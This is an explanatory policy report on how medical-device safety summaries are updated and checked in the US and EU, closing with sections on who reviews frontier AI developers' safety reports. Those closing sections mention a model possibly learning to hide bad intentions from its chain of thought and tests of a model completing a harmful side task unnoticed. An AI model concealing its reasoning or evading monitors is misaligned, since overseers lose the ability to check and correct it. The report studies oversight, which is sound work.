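| 180-day | Significant change in components, materials, design, software or labelling | 1,801 (16.7%) | No |
| Real-time | Minor change in design, software, sterilisation or labelling, which the FDA and the company review together | 1,239 (11.5%) | No |
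| Special | Labelling or manufacturing change that makes the device safer; the company can start before approval | 354 (3.3%) | No |
| 30-day notice or 135-day supplement | Change in manufacturing methods | 7,250 (67.3%) | No |

The first two types both cover significant design changes, but the FDA uses the 180-day route when the clinical data from the original approval should still apply to the changed device. The company then usually needs only new laboratory or animal tests. It must still include a summary in its application if the design change is significant, so the FDA often receives a document that could serve as the basis for an SSED, but the FDA has no duty to publish an SSED.

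### Changes that need no supplement

If a change doesn't affect safety or effectiveness, the company can make it first and tell the FDA in an annual report. It doesn't have to report trivial changes, such as a new colour for a label.

The FDA can also agree to a method in advance. A company that wants to extend a device's expiry date normally needs a supplement, but if the FDA has already approved the test protocol, the company can run the test, change the date and note the change in its annual report.

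A predetermined change control plan lets a company make planned changes to its device without a new supplement. Congress added these plans to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2022, in section 515C. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan before the company makes them. For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke-detection software on images from new scanners, and to release each version only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes.

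The FDA can describe such a plan in the SSED, because the plan is part of what it approved. But the company doesn't need a supplement to use the plan, so the FDA has no occasion to issue a new SSED when it does. A hospital would have to ask the company which version it has and how well that version did in the tests. This would be a much bigger problem for a product that changes as often as a frontier AI model.

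### How far devices move from the version first approved

*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) examined the FDA's records for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar devices from 1979 to 2012. In that period, the FDA approved 77 original PMAs and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. The original PMAs stayed active for a median of 15 years, and 79% of them had at least one supplement in 2012.

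Many of those supplements only changed how the company made the device. Excluding those, each PMA averaged 2.6 supplements a year. But 37% of all supplements involved a change to the design, or about 28 design changes per original approval. Of the 64 supplements the FDA approved through the 180-day route from 2010 to 2012, only 15 (23%) included new clinical data.

The number of supplements is a crude measure of how much a device has changed. Fifty small battery improvements may matter less to a patient than one decision to make a wire thinner. In *Medical Devices*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Maisel (2009) criticised the FDA but accepted that long clinical trials before approval can delay improvements. Maisel, a cardiologist and former chair of two FDA advisory panels, objected mainly to how much the agency relied on bench tests. These tests can't reproduce every patient's body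 or every surgeon's technique, and few studies have checked whether they predict how a device performs over many years.

Design changes rarely lead to an SSED. In the newer figures from Dubin and colleagues, companies filed 1,635 supplements for changes to design or components. Of these, 997 went through the real-time route, which is meant for minor changes, 614 through the 180-day route, and only 18 (1.1%) through the panel-track route. Most panel-track supplements (111 of 132) were for labelling changes, a category that probably includes new uses. A new SSED is therefore more likely to be about a new group of patients than a new design.

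The same study found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of a recall and a 32% higher risk of a recall in the most serious class. This doesn't show that the changes caused the recalls. Surgeons may use some devices more, which gives the company more reasons to improve them and more chances to discover faults. A few cases do suggest a link, though. In 2010 the FDA approved a design change to a protective sleeve (the "bend relief") at the pump end of the HeartMate II heart pump. In 2012 the pump had a recall of the most serious class because bend reliefs were becoming disconnected. The FDA's database doesn't link the two events, and Dubin and colleagues could link them only because another published source had analysed the case.

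Panel-track supplements have clinical data behind them, but the data are often not very strong. Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg (2017), in *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, found that fewer than half of the studies were randomised, blinded or controlled, and that most primary outcomes were surrogates. According to Dubin and colleagues, only a third of the trials were blinded. Panel-track supplements are the best-documented device changes because they get an SSED. Outsiders can't study most other changes this way.

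RAPS's *FDA Releases 180-Day PMA Memos* (2011) reports that the FDA began releasing some of its internal review memos on 180-day design changes. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA) Summary Review Memos for 180-Day Design Changes* describes this as a pilot programme that covers only some supplements.

The FDA can be franker in the memos than in an SSED. In a memo about a group of Medtronic heart devices, it discloses that it sent the company a "not approvable" letter with seven concerns in April 2011, and that the company responded in October. The SSED template has no heading for this kind of history, though a surgeon might well want to know what the seven concerns were.

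### The Sprint Fidelis lead

A wire called a lead connects an implantable defibrillator to the heart and carries the shock that restarts a normal rhythm. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was thinner than earlier leads. NEJM Clinician's *ICD Lead Recall Frightens Patients, Physicians Alike* (2007) reports that the thinner design made it immediately popular and soon the company's best-selling defibrillator lead.

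The FDA approved the Fidelis lead in 2004 as a 180-day supplement to a PMA that Medtronic had submitted in 1992. Medtronic had filed more than 30 supplements in between, and according to Maisel, the Fidelis barely resembled the original lead. He told Congress that the FDA approved the Fidelis without any human clinical data and didn't require a study of it after it went on sale.

A 180-day supplement doesn't produce an SSED, so the Fidelis had none. At best, a doctor could have looked for an SSED on the 1992 lead. The FDA files supplements under the original application number, and its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for another Medtronic lead has a note that the device may have changed and readers should check the supplements. But a supplement's entry can be very short, like one from 2007 for the Fidelis.

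Signs of trouble appeared in several places, none of them a summary:

- **January and February 2007.** There were 152 reports of injuries in two months, against 27 in the same months of 2006, according to Public Citizen's *Letter Urging an Investigation of Medtronic Defibrillator Recall*. The group, which campaigns for consumers, acknowledged that part of the rise came from leads having been in patients for longer.
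- **February 2007.** The FDA began to monitor the lead closely after the cardiologist Robert Hauser contacted it, according to The Silver Sheet's *Medtronic in hot seat over Fidelis recall*.
- **21 March 2007.** Medtronic told doctors about fractures at two places on the lead.
- **3 July 2007.** The FDA approved a design change. In *P920015 S037*, a copy of the database record, a single sentence describes changes to improve the lead's handling and the strength of one leg of its connector. It doesn't mention fractures, although Medtronic later reported that some had occurred in that leg.
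- **15 October 2007.** Medtronic stopped selling the lead and told doctors to stop implanting it. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, and posted its own record ten days later, as the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007) shows.

By then surgeons had implanted about 268,000 of the leads, 172,000 of them in the United States, according to the FDA. Medtronic reported 665 confirmed fractures, and five deaths to which a fracture may have contributed, in its letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007).

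A doctor who followed all of this in the spring of 2007 might still reasonably have kept using the lead. NEJM Clinician notes that fractures then seemed no more frequent than in other leads, though they occurred in an unusual place. The evidence on failure rates was still ambiguous in October. Medtronic's analysis of returned leads suggested that 99.2% survived for 30 months, but the company pointed out that this was too optimistic because doctors don't return every failed lead. Its follow-up study found a survival rate of 97.7%, compared with 99.1% for an older model. The difference wasn't yet statistically significant, though Medtronic expected it to become so.

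An SSED in 2004 would have had to disclose that nobody had tested the lead in patients. The FDA already knew this, and it was the most useful thing the public could have learned at the time. Nobody could have predicted the fractures from the SSED, but a doctor who knew about the missing testing might have kept to the older model until there was more evidence.

The need for information also continued after the recall. Removing a lead is dangerous, with major complications in 1.4% to 7.3% of cases in the studies that Medtronic cited, so its panel of independent doctors advised against removing working leads as a precaution. Most patients therefore had to keep theirs. In August 2008 one of Maisel's patients fractured his lead by pulling a shirt over his head, and he had a cardiac arrest but survived. Medtronic promised to publish performance updates every six months, but these were the company's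 own reports.

The FDA posted some of the file in its *CDRH FOIA Electronic Reading Room* on 11 June 2013, more than five years after the recall. It posted documents on four supplements, four of Medtronic's annual reports and the results of clinical and bench tests.

By contrast, the FDA approved Medtronic's later small-diameter lead, OmniaSecure, as an original PMA in April 2025 and published a 46-page SSED for it. One approval doesn't show that the FDA now treats all new leads this way.

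### The yearly update in Europe

The EU requires manufacturers to keep the SSCP up to date for as long as they sell the device. After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer gathers further clinical data through post-market clinical follow-up and writes a periodic safety update report, which covers what it has learned about risks and benefits and any corrective action it has taken. For class III devices and most other implants, the manufacturer must update both at least once a year and review the SSCP at the same time. For class IIa implants, the safety report is due only every two years.

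The Medical Device Coordination Group describes the process:

1. The manufacturer checks whether the new reports make anything in the SSCP wrong or incomplete. If so, it revises the SSCP.
2. It sends the revised SSCP to the notified body along with the safety report.
3. The notified body evaluates the safety report, then validates the SSCP against it.
4. The notified body uploads the new version to EUDAMED within 15 days of validating it.
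5. New translations follow within 105 days, on the same timetable as a first English translation.

The notified body must validate any new or changed information in the SSCP, except for strictly editorial changes. Updating the summary for a new edition of a technical standard can wait until the next revision. If the notified body has not validated the first version, as can happen with sutures and some other implants, it can also postpone validating the update.

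The group also expects the new version to include the kind of information that the Fidelis doctors had to find elsewhere. The manufacturer should report any side effect that has become more likely, any significant rise in the number or severity of incidents, and any emerging risks or unexpected failures it is still investigating. If it has recalled or repaired devices, it should give the date and explain what happened.

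These updates can still be slow. If a new type of fracture appears one month after the manufacturer finishes its yearly safety report, the next report could be 11 months away. The upload can take 15 days and the translation a further 105, so a doctor who relies on the Portuguese version might wait about 15 months, plus the time for validation. The group sets no deadline for validation and only asks both sides to keep it short. The manufacturer also has to pay for the notified body's work each time. Letters to doctors and recall notices will nearly always deliver urgent warnings faster.

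The yearly check is also narrower than the first one, because the notified body compares the SSCP with the safety report instead of the wider technical documentation.

To renew the certificate for a class III device or most class IIb implants, the manufacturer must submit an SSCP that it has updated within the past 12 months, even if there are no new data.

### Revision history

Each SSCP keeps the same reference number throughout its life. Its revision history should give the number, date and validation status of each revision and describe the main changes.

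This is more than an SSED offers, but a reader may not learn much from it. The group asks for a "description of the main changes" but doesn't define how detailed it should be. "Updated clinical data" would qualify, but so would the far more useful "five-year fracture rate revised from 2% to 4%". The newly validated version replaces the old one in EUDAMED, so a patient who wants to compare the wording may need to have saved an earlier copy.

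### Whether manufacturers update on time

There seem to be no published figures on this. During routine surveillance, the notified body has to verify that the manufacturer has updated the SSCP appropriately, but the group doesn't ask it to publish its findings. Integrum issued consecutive revisions of OPRA's patient summary in 2024 and 2025, which fits a yearly cycle, but this is only one company's record.

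A manufacturer only has to revise an SSCP if something has changed, so an old date doesn't prove that an update is late. An outsider would need the safety report to know whether anything has changed. Recalls would make a better test. A researcher could take every European recall of a class III device in a given year and check how many months passed before the device's SSCP mentioned it.

### Withdrawn certificates

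The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance covers new certificates, yearly updates and renewals, but not what happens to the SSCP when a notified body withdraws a certificate. The FDA must publish another detailed summary when it withdraws an approval.

The gap matters because patients may still have an implant after its certificate is withdrawn. Only the notified body can manage SSCPs in EUDAMED, and it may have little contact with the manufacturer after the withdrawal. If the old SSCP stays online unchanged, patients could read a favourable account of a device that is no longer allowed on the market. If it is removed, people who still have the implant lose the main public record of its risks. It would be better to keep the last version online, with a notice at the top giving the date and reason for the withdrawal.

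## What does validation cost, and why does the Commission want to end it as a separate step?

A notified body charges a median of €2,745 to validate an SSCP, according to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a working paper accompanying its plan to revise the MDR. That is about 5% of what the manufacturer spends on writing and translating the document. The Commission wants to end validation as a separate step because the notified body already receives the draft SSCP with the rest of the technical documentation. This argument is fairly good for the first version of an SSCP but much weaker for updates.

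### The proposed Article 32

The Commission published its proposal, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025. The proposal would rewrite the first paragraph of Article 32 but leave the list of required contents almost unchanged.

| | Current rules | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices covered | All implants and class III devices, except custom-made and investigational ones | Class IIb implants and class III devices, with the same exceptions and a new one for well-established technologies |
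| Who must find it clear | The intended user and, where relevant, the patient | The intended user |
| Notified body's task | Validate the SSCP | Receive the draft as part of the technical documentation |
| Who puts it in EUDAMED | The notified body | The manufacturer |

Well-established technologies are simple, stable types of device with a long market history. The MDR currently gives lighter treatment to devices it lists, such as sutures and staples. The European Commission would replace the lists with a definition, so that the rules can cover more devices without a new law each time. Implants that meet the definition would be exempt from the SSCP, even in class III, but patients and doctors couldn't simply look up which ones qualify.

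The Commission also plans to reclassify well-established components of artificial joints and spinal discs, so a hip component that counts as well-established could lose its SSCP. The metal-on-metal hips that helped to bring about the MDR were a variation on a familiar kind of implant, so it matters how much a design can change before it stops being "well-established".

For most implants the intended user is the surgeon, so the manufacturer would no longer have to write anything for the patient. Patients are the intended users of some class III devices, and the manufacturers of those devices would still have to write clearly for them.

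The manufacturer would have to submit a draft to the notified body and make sure that EUDAMED contains a summary. The new Article 32 doesn't expressly require anyone to check that the two match. A change to Article 29 might fill part of this gap. It would require the notified body to confirm in EUDAMED that certain information about class III devices and class IIb implants is correct, and Article 32 treats the SSCP as part of the device information that Article 29 covers. If this duty extends to the SSCP, the two articles leave open whether the notified body must read the text or only check that the right file is attached.

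### The case for dropping the separate check

The Commission mainly argues that validation duplicates work. A reviewer who has just assessed a class III device's technical documentation should be able to spot a summary that leaves out some trial results. The Commission sees no need for a second procedure with its own fee.

Notified bodies gave the Commission another reason when they complained in its consultation that the rules on validation contradict the rules on sampling. For class IIa implants, a notified body assesses the technical documentation of only some of the devices on a certificate, but it must eventually validate an SSCP for every device on it, so it has to check some summaries against files it has never assessed. The Commission would solve this by requiring SSCPs only for devices whose files the notified body always assesses.

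The Commission's estimate reveals a weakness in the duplication argument, because it counts the whole validation fee as a saving. If reviewers keep checking the summary as carefully as they do now, they will still spend the time, and the notified body will presumably charge for it as part of the file review. The full saving is possible only if reviewers check less. Some of the fee may pay for paperwork that the change would make unnecessary, such as uploading the document and tracking versions, but the Commission doesn't separate this from the cost of reading the summary.

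The notified body would keep some power over the first version of the summary. The draft would still be part of the application, and Article 32 would still require the same contents, so a reviewer could treat the omission of a trial as a fault in the documentation and delay the certificate. A reviewer who disliked the tone would have a weaker legal basis for demanding changes, because the law would no longer require the notified body to approve the summary.

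### Updates after certification

The proposal would change more for updates. Today the notified body has to validate any new information in a revised SSCP. Under the proposal, it would look at the SSCP after certification only if it selected that device's file during surveillance.

Suppose a manufacturer gets a certificate for a knee implant in 2028 with good two-year results. In 2031 the manufacturer's follow-up study shows that the implant comes loose twice as often as expected, and it revises the SSCP to say that results "remain within the range reported for similar devices". At present, the notified body has to check that sentence against the safety report. Under the new rules the manufacturer could publish it straight away, and perhaps nobody outside the company would ever check it against the data.

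Other parts of the proposal would leave fewer occasions for a check:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead of renewing them, which would remove the point at which a manufacturer now has to submit a recently updated SSCP.
- Manufacturers would update their safety reports less often. In its cost model, the Commission halves the yearly cost of these reports for class III devices and implants, as one would expect if they became due every two years.
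- Notified bodies could audit a manufacturer every two years instead of every year if it had a good record.
- Manufacturers could use predetermined change control plans, like those the FDA already approves.

The Commission wants to end validation as a separate step and, at the same time, reduce the notified body's regular checks of the device's file. Each change may be reasonable on its own. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that compliance costs were disproportionate and fell especially on small companies and makers of niche devices. But dropping validation would be safer if the notified body saw the file at regular intervals.

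### The cost of one summary

The Commission's figures come from notified bodies, manufacturers and experts. They are estimates, with a low and a high value on either side of the median:

| Item | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First validation | €2,076 | €2,745 | €4,068 |
| Validation of an update | €1,697 | €2,407 | €3,624 |
| Writing and translation | €42,000 | €56,000 | €70,000 |

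The manufacturer spends €56,000, of which €6,000 goes to writing and €50,000 to translation. Validation costs €2,745, which is 4.9% of that total but almost half the cost of writing. The cost of writing is the better comparison because the notified body reads the original text but doesn't check the translations.

The 5% figure also excludes updates. Validating the first summary and four yearly updates would cost about €12,400 over five years, or 22% of the cost of writing and translating the original. The true share would be lower, because the manufacturer also has to write and translate each update. It would be lower still for a stable device whose summary doesn't need revising every year.

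Even €12,400 is small compared with other costs of selling an implant. The European Commission assumes that certifying the technical documentation for one such device costs €75,000. The burden of validation depends much more on how many units a company sells than on the fee. Validation adds about €2.50 to the cost of each unit if surgeons implant 5,000 over five years, but almost €250 if they implant only 50 because the device treats a rare condition.

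Whether validation is worth the money depends on how often it corrects something important. If one draft in 20 had a serious omission that only validation would catch, each correction would cost about €55,000. That seems reasonable for a heart valve that tens of thousands of people will receive, but too much for an ordinary suture. Nobody has published the error rate, and Gibbs gave no counts for the mistakes she kept seeing in drafts.

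### The €65 million estimate

The Commission puts the median saving from all its changes to the summaries at about €65 million, with a range from €48 million to €91 million. More than a quarter of the median comes from the summaries for diagnostic tests (SSPs). In millions of euros, with rounding:

| Source of the saving | SSCPs | SSPs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No first validation | 18.2 | 2.5 | 20.7 |
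| No validation of updates | 16.0 | 4.0 | 19.9 |
| Fewer pages | 13.1 | 11.3 | 24.4 |
| All changes | 47.3 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Ending the validation of SSCPs therefore accounts for about €34 million, roughly half the total.

The Commission had no direct count of SSCPs, so it took the number of safety reports in a survey of 26 notified bodies, scaled it up to cover the others, and assumed that one SSCP covers the same group of devices as one safety report. This gave an estimate of 7,252 SSCPs, of which 6,603 were for class III devices and class IIb implants and 649 were for class IIa implants.

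Multiplying 7,252 by the median fee gives €19.9 million, more than the €18.2 million in the Commission's table. At the median fee, the table's total corresponds to about 6,635 validations, which is almost exactly the number of summaries in the higher classes plus one in twenty of those for class IIa implants. The Commission probably assumed that notified bodies validate only a small sample of the class IIa summaries in a given year.

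Part of the saving from fewer pages comes from dropping the patient section of SSCPs. The Commission assumed that 16% of SSCPs have this section and that it takes up 20% of their pages. If cost is proportional to length, dropping it saves an average of €11,200 per SSCP, or €13 million across 1,168 SSCPs. The 16% is an estimate from industry and experts. It seems low, because the Medical Device Coordination Group asks for a patient section for every implant that comes with an implant card, although many simple implants, such as screws and plates, don't need a card. If half of all SSCPs had a patient section, the saving would be about €41 million. The rest of the saving comes from summaries for diagnostic tests, mostly from removing information that already appears in the instructions for use.

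Only €20 million of the €65 million saving, the part for validating updates, recurs every year. The rest is one-off, because a manufacturer pays for the first validation once and the Commission's page savings come from the cost of producing a whole summary. Spread over five years, these one-off items would save about €9 million a year, bringing the total to roughly €29 million a year. That is about 1% of the more than €3 billion a year that the Commission gives as the total saving from all its proposed measures.

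On the other hand, the Commission's calculation covers the savings from ending validation and shortening documents, but not from the summaries that manufacturers would no longer have to write at all. These may be among the largest savings. At €56,000 each, the 649 SSCPs for class IIa implants cost about €36 million to produce, twice the cost of validating every SSCP for the first time. Exempting well-established technologies would add to the savings, but the Commission doesn't estimate how many SSCPs that would affect.

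### Cheaper ways to keep the check

The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment. It argued that one was neither necessary nor appropriate given the timing, and that its targeted measures had no viable alternatives. The SSCP measure, at least, had some fairly obvious alternatives.

Translation is the best place to look for savings. At median costs, a manufacturer would save as much by cutting its translation bill by 5.5% as by skipping the first validation. The Commission already suggests that member states consider accepting information in languages that medical professionals commonly understand. Avoiding half the translation costs for the 6,603 summaries in the higher classes would save manufacturers about €165 million, nearly five times what ending validation of SSCPs would save. Fewer translations would hurt patients who don't read English, though surgeons in countries such as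 Portugal or Poland could probably use the English text.

The proposal would also let the Commission set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees, with reductions for small companies. The Commission could then cap the price of validation, which would help the niche manufacturers it is most worried about. Alternatively, notified bodies could validate an update only if it changes a result, a risk or a warning. If a quarter of updates did so, the yearly cost of checking them would fall from €16 million to €4 million, and notified bodies would still read the ones most likely to matter to patients.

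### The positions of industry, notified bodies, consumers and doctors

MedTech Europe (2026), the association of device and diagnostics companies, broadly supports the Commission's proposal but argues that the legal text doesn't yet achieve everything the Commission promises. In the earlier consultation, some companies told the Commission that the summaries overlap with other documents, and asked for less validation and translation. The complaint about overlap is more convincing for diagnostic tests than for implants. An implant's instructions may list the same warnings and side effects as its summary, but they are unlikely to compare the evidence for the implant with the evidence for its alternatives.

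Notified bodies would lose the validation fees but have more time for other reviews, which would help because they have struggled to keep up with applications. Their association, Team-NB (2026), raised concerns in its April response about the proposed treatment of well-established technologies. The definition of these technologies would determine which class III devices and class IIb implants are exempt from the SSCP.

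In *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants the Commission to adopt a list of well-established technologies. With a list, anyone could check whether an implant should have an SSCP. BEUC also opposes making it easier for a manufacturer to rely on data from an equivalent device, because this could weaken the clinical evidence.

BEUC's *Key points on medical devices* (2026) argues for keeping the first reassessment of a certificate after five years. The certificate could then become valid indefinitely, unless the device falls short of the safety requirements. BEUC argues that checks after a device goes on sale are less thorough, so regulators shouldn't rely on them too much to remove bad devices. A compulsory reassessment would also give the notified body a chance to compare the SSCP with five years of new data.

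BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, accepts the need for simpler rules but insists that they not reduce safety or the transparency of clinical evidence. Like BEUC, it is concerned about equivalence, and its position paper includes examples of devices approved on that basis. If the Commission makes the conditions for equivalence more flexible, as it wants to, the statement of equivalence in the SSCP would matter to more doctors. That statement is one of those that most need an outside check, because the manufacturer has a motive to keep it brief.

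The Commission heard far more from companies than from the people who use their devices. Of the 427 submissions it counted in its last call for evidence, 260 (61%) came from companies and business associations. Another 37 came from EU citizens, five from notified bodies, one from a consumer organisation and 36 from other non-governmental organisations. Companies know their own costs better than anyone, but they are less well placed to say how much a patient gains from a readable summary.

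### Patients and doctors as readers

The Commission's savings estimate counts the cost of the patient section but not its benefit, and it gives no figures for how many patients or doctors find, read or understand an SSCP. The Commission says only that clinicians, patients and researchers would still have access to the information about higher-risk devices. They would, but patients may not understand a document written for surgeons.

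At €11,200, the patient section would cost just over €1 per patient for an implant that 10,000 people receive, or about €11 per reader if only one in ten reads it. For a device with 100 patients, it would cost €112 per patient. That might justify dropping the section for the rarest devices, although their patients may also have the fewest other sources of information.

Low readership so far would be weak evidence against the summaries, because the Commission's evaluation covered the period up to the end of 2024, when patients usually still had to look for SSCPs on manufacturers' websites.

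Better evidence would be easy to collect. The Commission could count how often people open each SSCP in EUDAMED. Researchers could also give one group of patients the lay section and another group the version for professionals, then ask each group how often the device fails and what the alternatives are. If the two groups answered equally well, the Commission would have a good reason to drop the lay section. Manufacturers that ran readability tests may already have useful results.

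### Where the law stands

Validation remains compulsory until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a new text. Oliver Schenk, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, has been leading work on the proposal in the Parliament's public health committee. His draft report, published on 1 July 2026, contains more than 130 amendments. According to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), some amendments would simplify the rules further and others would restore duties that the Commission wanted to remove.

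The committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană summarises the committee's press release in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The members support the reform's aims but insist that it must not lower patient safety standards. They want notified bodies to make more use of earlier assessments instead of asking for new documents, and they want to exempt certain device updates from full reassessment. They also encourage member states to accept information in languages that medical professionals commonly understand, which could reduce the cost of translating SSCPs if the proposal covers those documents.

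The news report doesn't mention Article 32, so it is unclear whether the committee accepted the end of separate validation. The full Parliament expected to vote during its session of 14–17 December. It could then start negotiations with the Council, and either side could still try to keep validation or the section for patients.

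## What do frontier AI developers publish today, and who checks it?

Frontier AI developers write their own public safety documents, and no law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires anyone else to check them before publication. Outsiders often test the models but much less often check what developers write about them. In the best-documented cases, the nonprofit METR reviewed what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written.

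### System cards

A developer's own staff write its system cards. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports released with each major launch, including the card for GPT-6 Astra. He later resigned because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the Astra card already contained plenty of warnings for anyone who read it closely. So a card written inside the company can be candid, though the lead author's worries may have helped in this case.

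Developers often let outsiders test a model before release and report the results in its system card. METR's *Updates* page lists such evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A tester can find out that a model is better at hacking than the developer claims. But much of a system card covers things only the developer saw, such as how it trained the model, what its internal monitoring picked up and what its staff think of the model. Testers can learn little about whether those parts are right from testing the finished model.

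### Risk reports

A risk report presents the developer's overall argument about how dangerous its models are. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework. The schedule doesn't depend on product launches, so a report can also cover models that the company uses only internally.

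The format began with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which names its four authors and two internal reviewers. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is much longer. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) sets out eight claims with the evidence for each, then lists limitations, which makes it close to a safety case. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

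Anthropic can be frank in these reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the company used the August report to disclose an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against biological weapons. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR has published reviews of the report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but not of the one on biological weapons.

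### The state laws

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the report includes the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, and any third-party evaluations. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, have fuller duties. A developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits, but the final law does not require them.

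SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that makes one faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can seek. The ban probably covers voluntary risk reports as well as compulsory ones, because it applies to a developer's statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that misreads its own data and publishes the mistake may therefore face no penalty.

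New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York act doesn't require an audit either.

Illinois's law, SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further. A developer can meet the basic publication duty with a system card, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains, but from 2028 a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work, explain each deviation, and recommend improvements. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to a summary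 by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself. The permitted grounds include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security (DLA Piper, 2026). DLA Piper says the developer sends state authorities the redacted version, while Cooley (2026) says only that the developer provides "the audit report". If DLA Piper is right, the state may see no more of the auditor's criticism than the public does.

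The audit will come too late to correct a system card before anyone relies on it. An auditor who visits in December 2028 could be reviewing a card from that January, for a model the company has already replaced. It also isn't clear how closely auditors will compare the wording of each card with the company's data, since their main task is to assess compliance.

Compliance also depends on what the developer promised. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he considers weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports Calvin's complaint that this framework has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. If that's correct, an auditor using this framework could find Anthropic compliant without checking some of the risks that METR examines.

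### The EU's full report and public summary

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It also requires a public summary of the training data, but not a public safety report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details of safety reporting. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

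Under the Code, a developer prepares two versions of its account:

- **The Model Report** goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It contains the risk assessment, the safeguards, the reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should normally have it by the time the model goes on the market, though it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 working days for the rest.
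- **The summarised version** is for the public. The developer publishes it only if and to the extent that this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. It describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its security.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the full report or the summary before release. It has the full report and could check the summary against it, but the Code doesn't require this, whereas a notified body currently has to check an SSCP against the manufacturer's file. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, a rule that protects the regulator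 better than readers of the summary.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although developers give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It therefore still depends on developers for access to their models.

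For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts of the report with and without redactions and gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers. This matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up.

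Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest example of an outsider's questions correcting a developer's account before the public saw it. METR found the problem by asking about training rather than by testing the model.

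METR had less success checking Anthropic's answers directly. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, but managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched Anthropic's. METR also couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, examined five passages that Anthropic had redacted. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. The review judged all five redactions reasonable on the whole, but said that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one with little downside, and had labelled another as intellectual property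 when it was only commercially sensitive.

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they may not know that information was left out. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included other information that the company shared with it privately, some of which bore on published results. For example, Anthropic told METR that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a harmful side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the company's other experiments.

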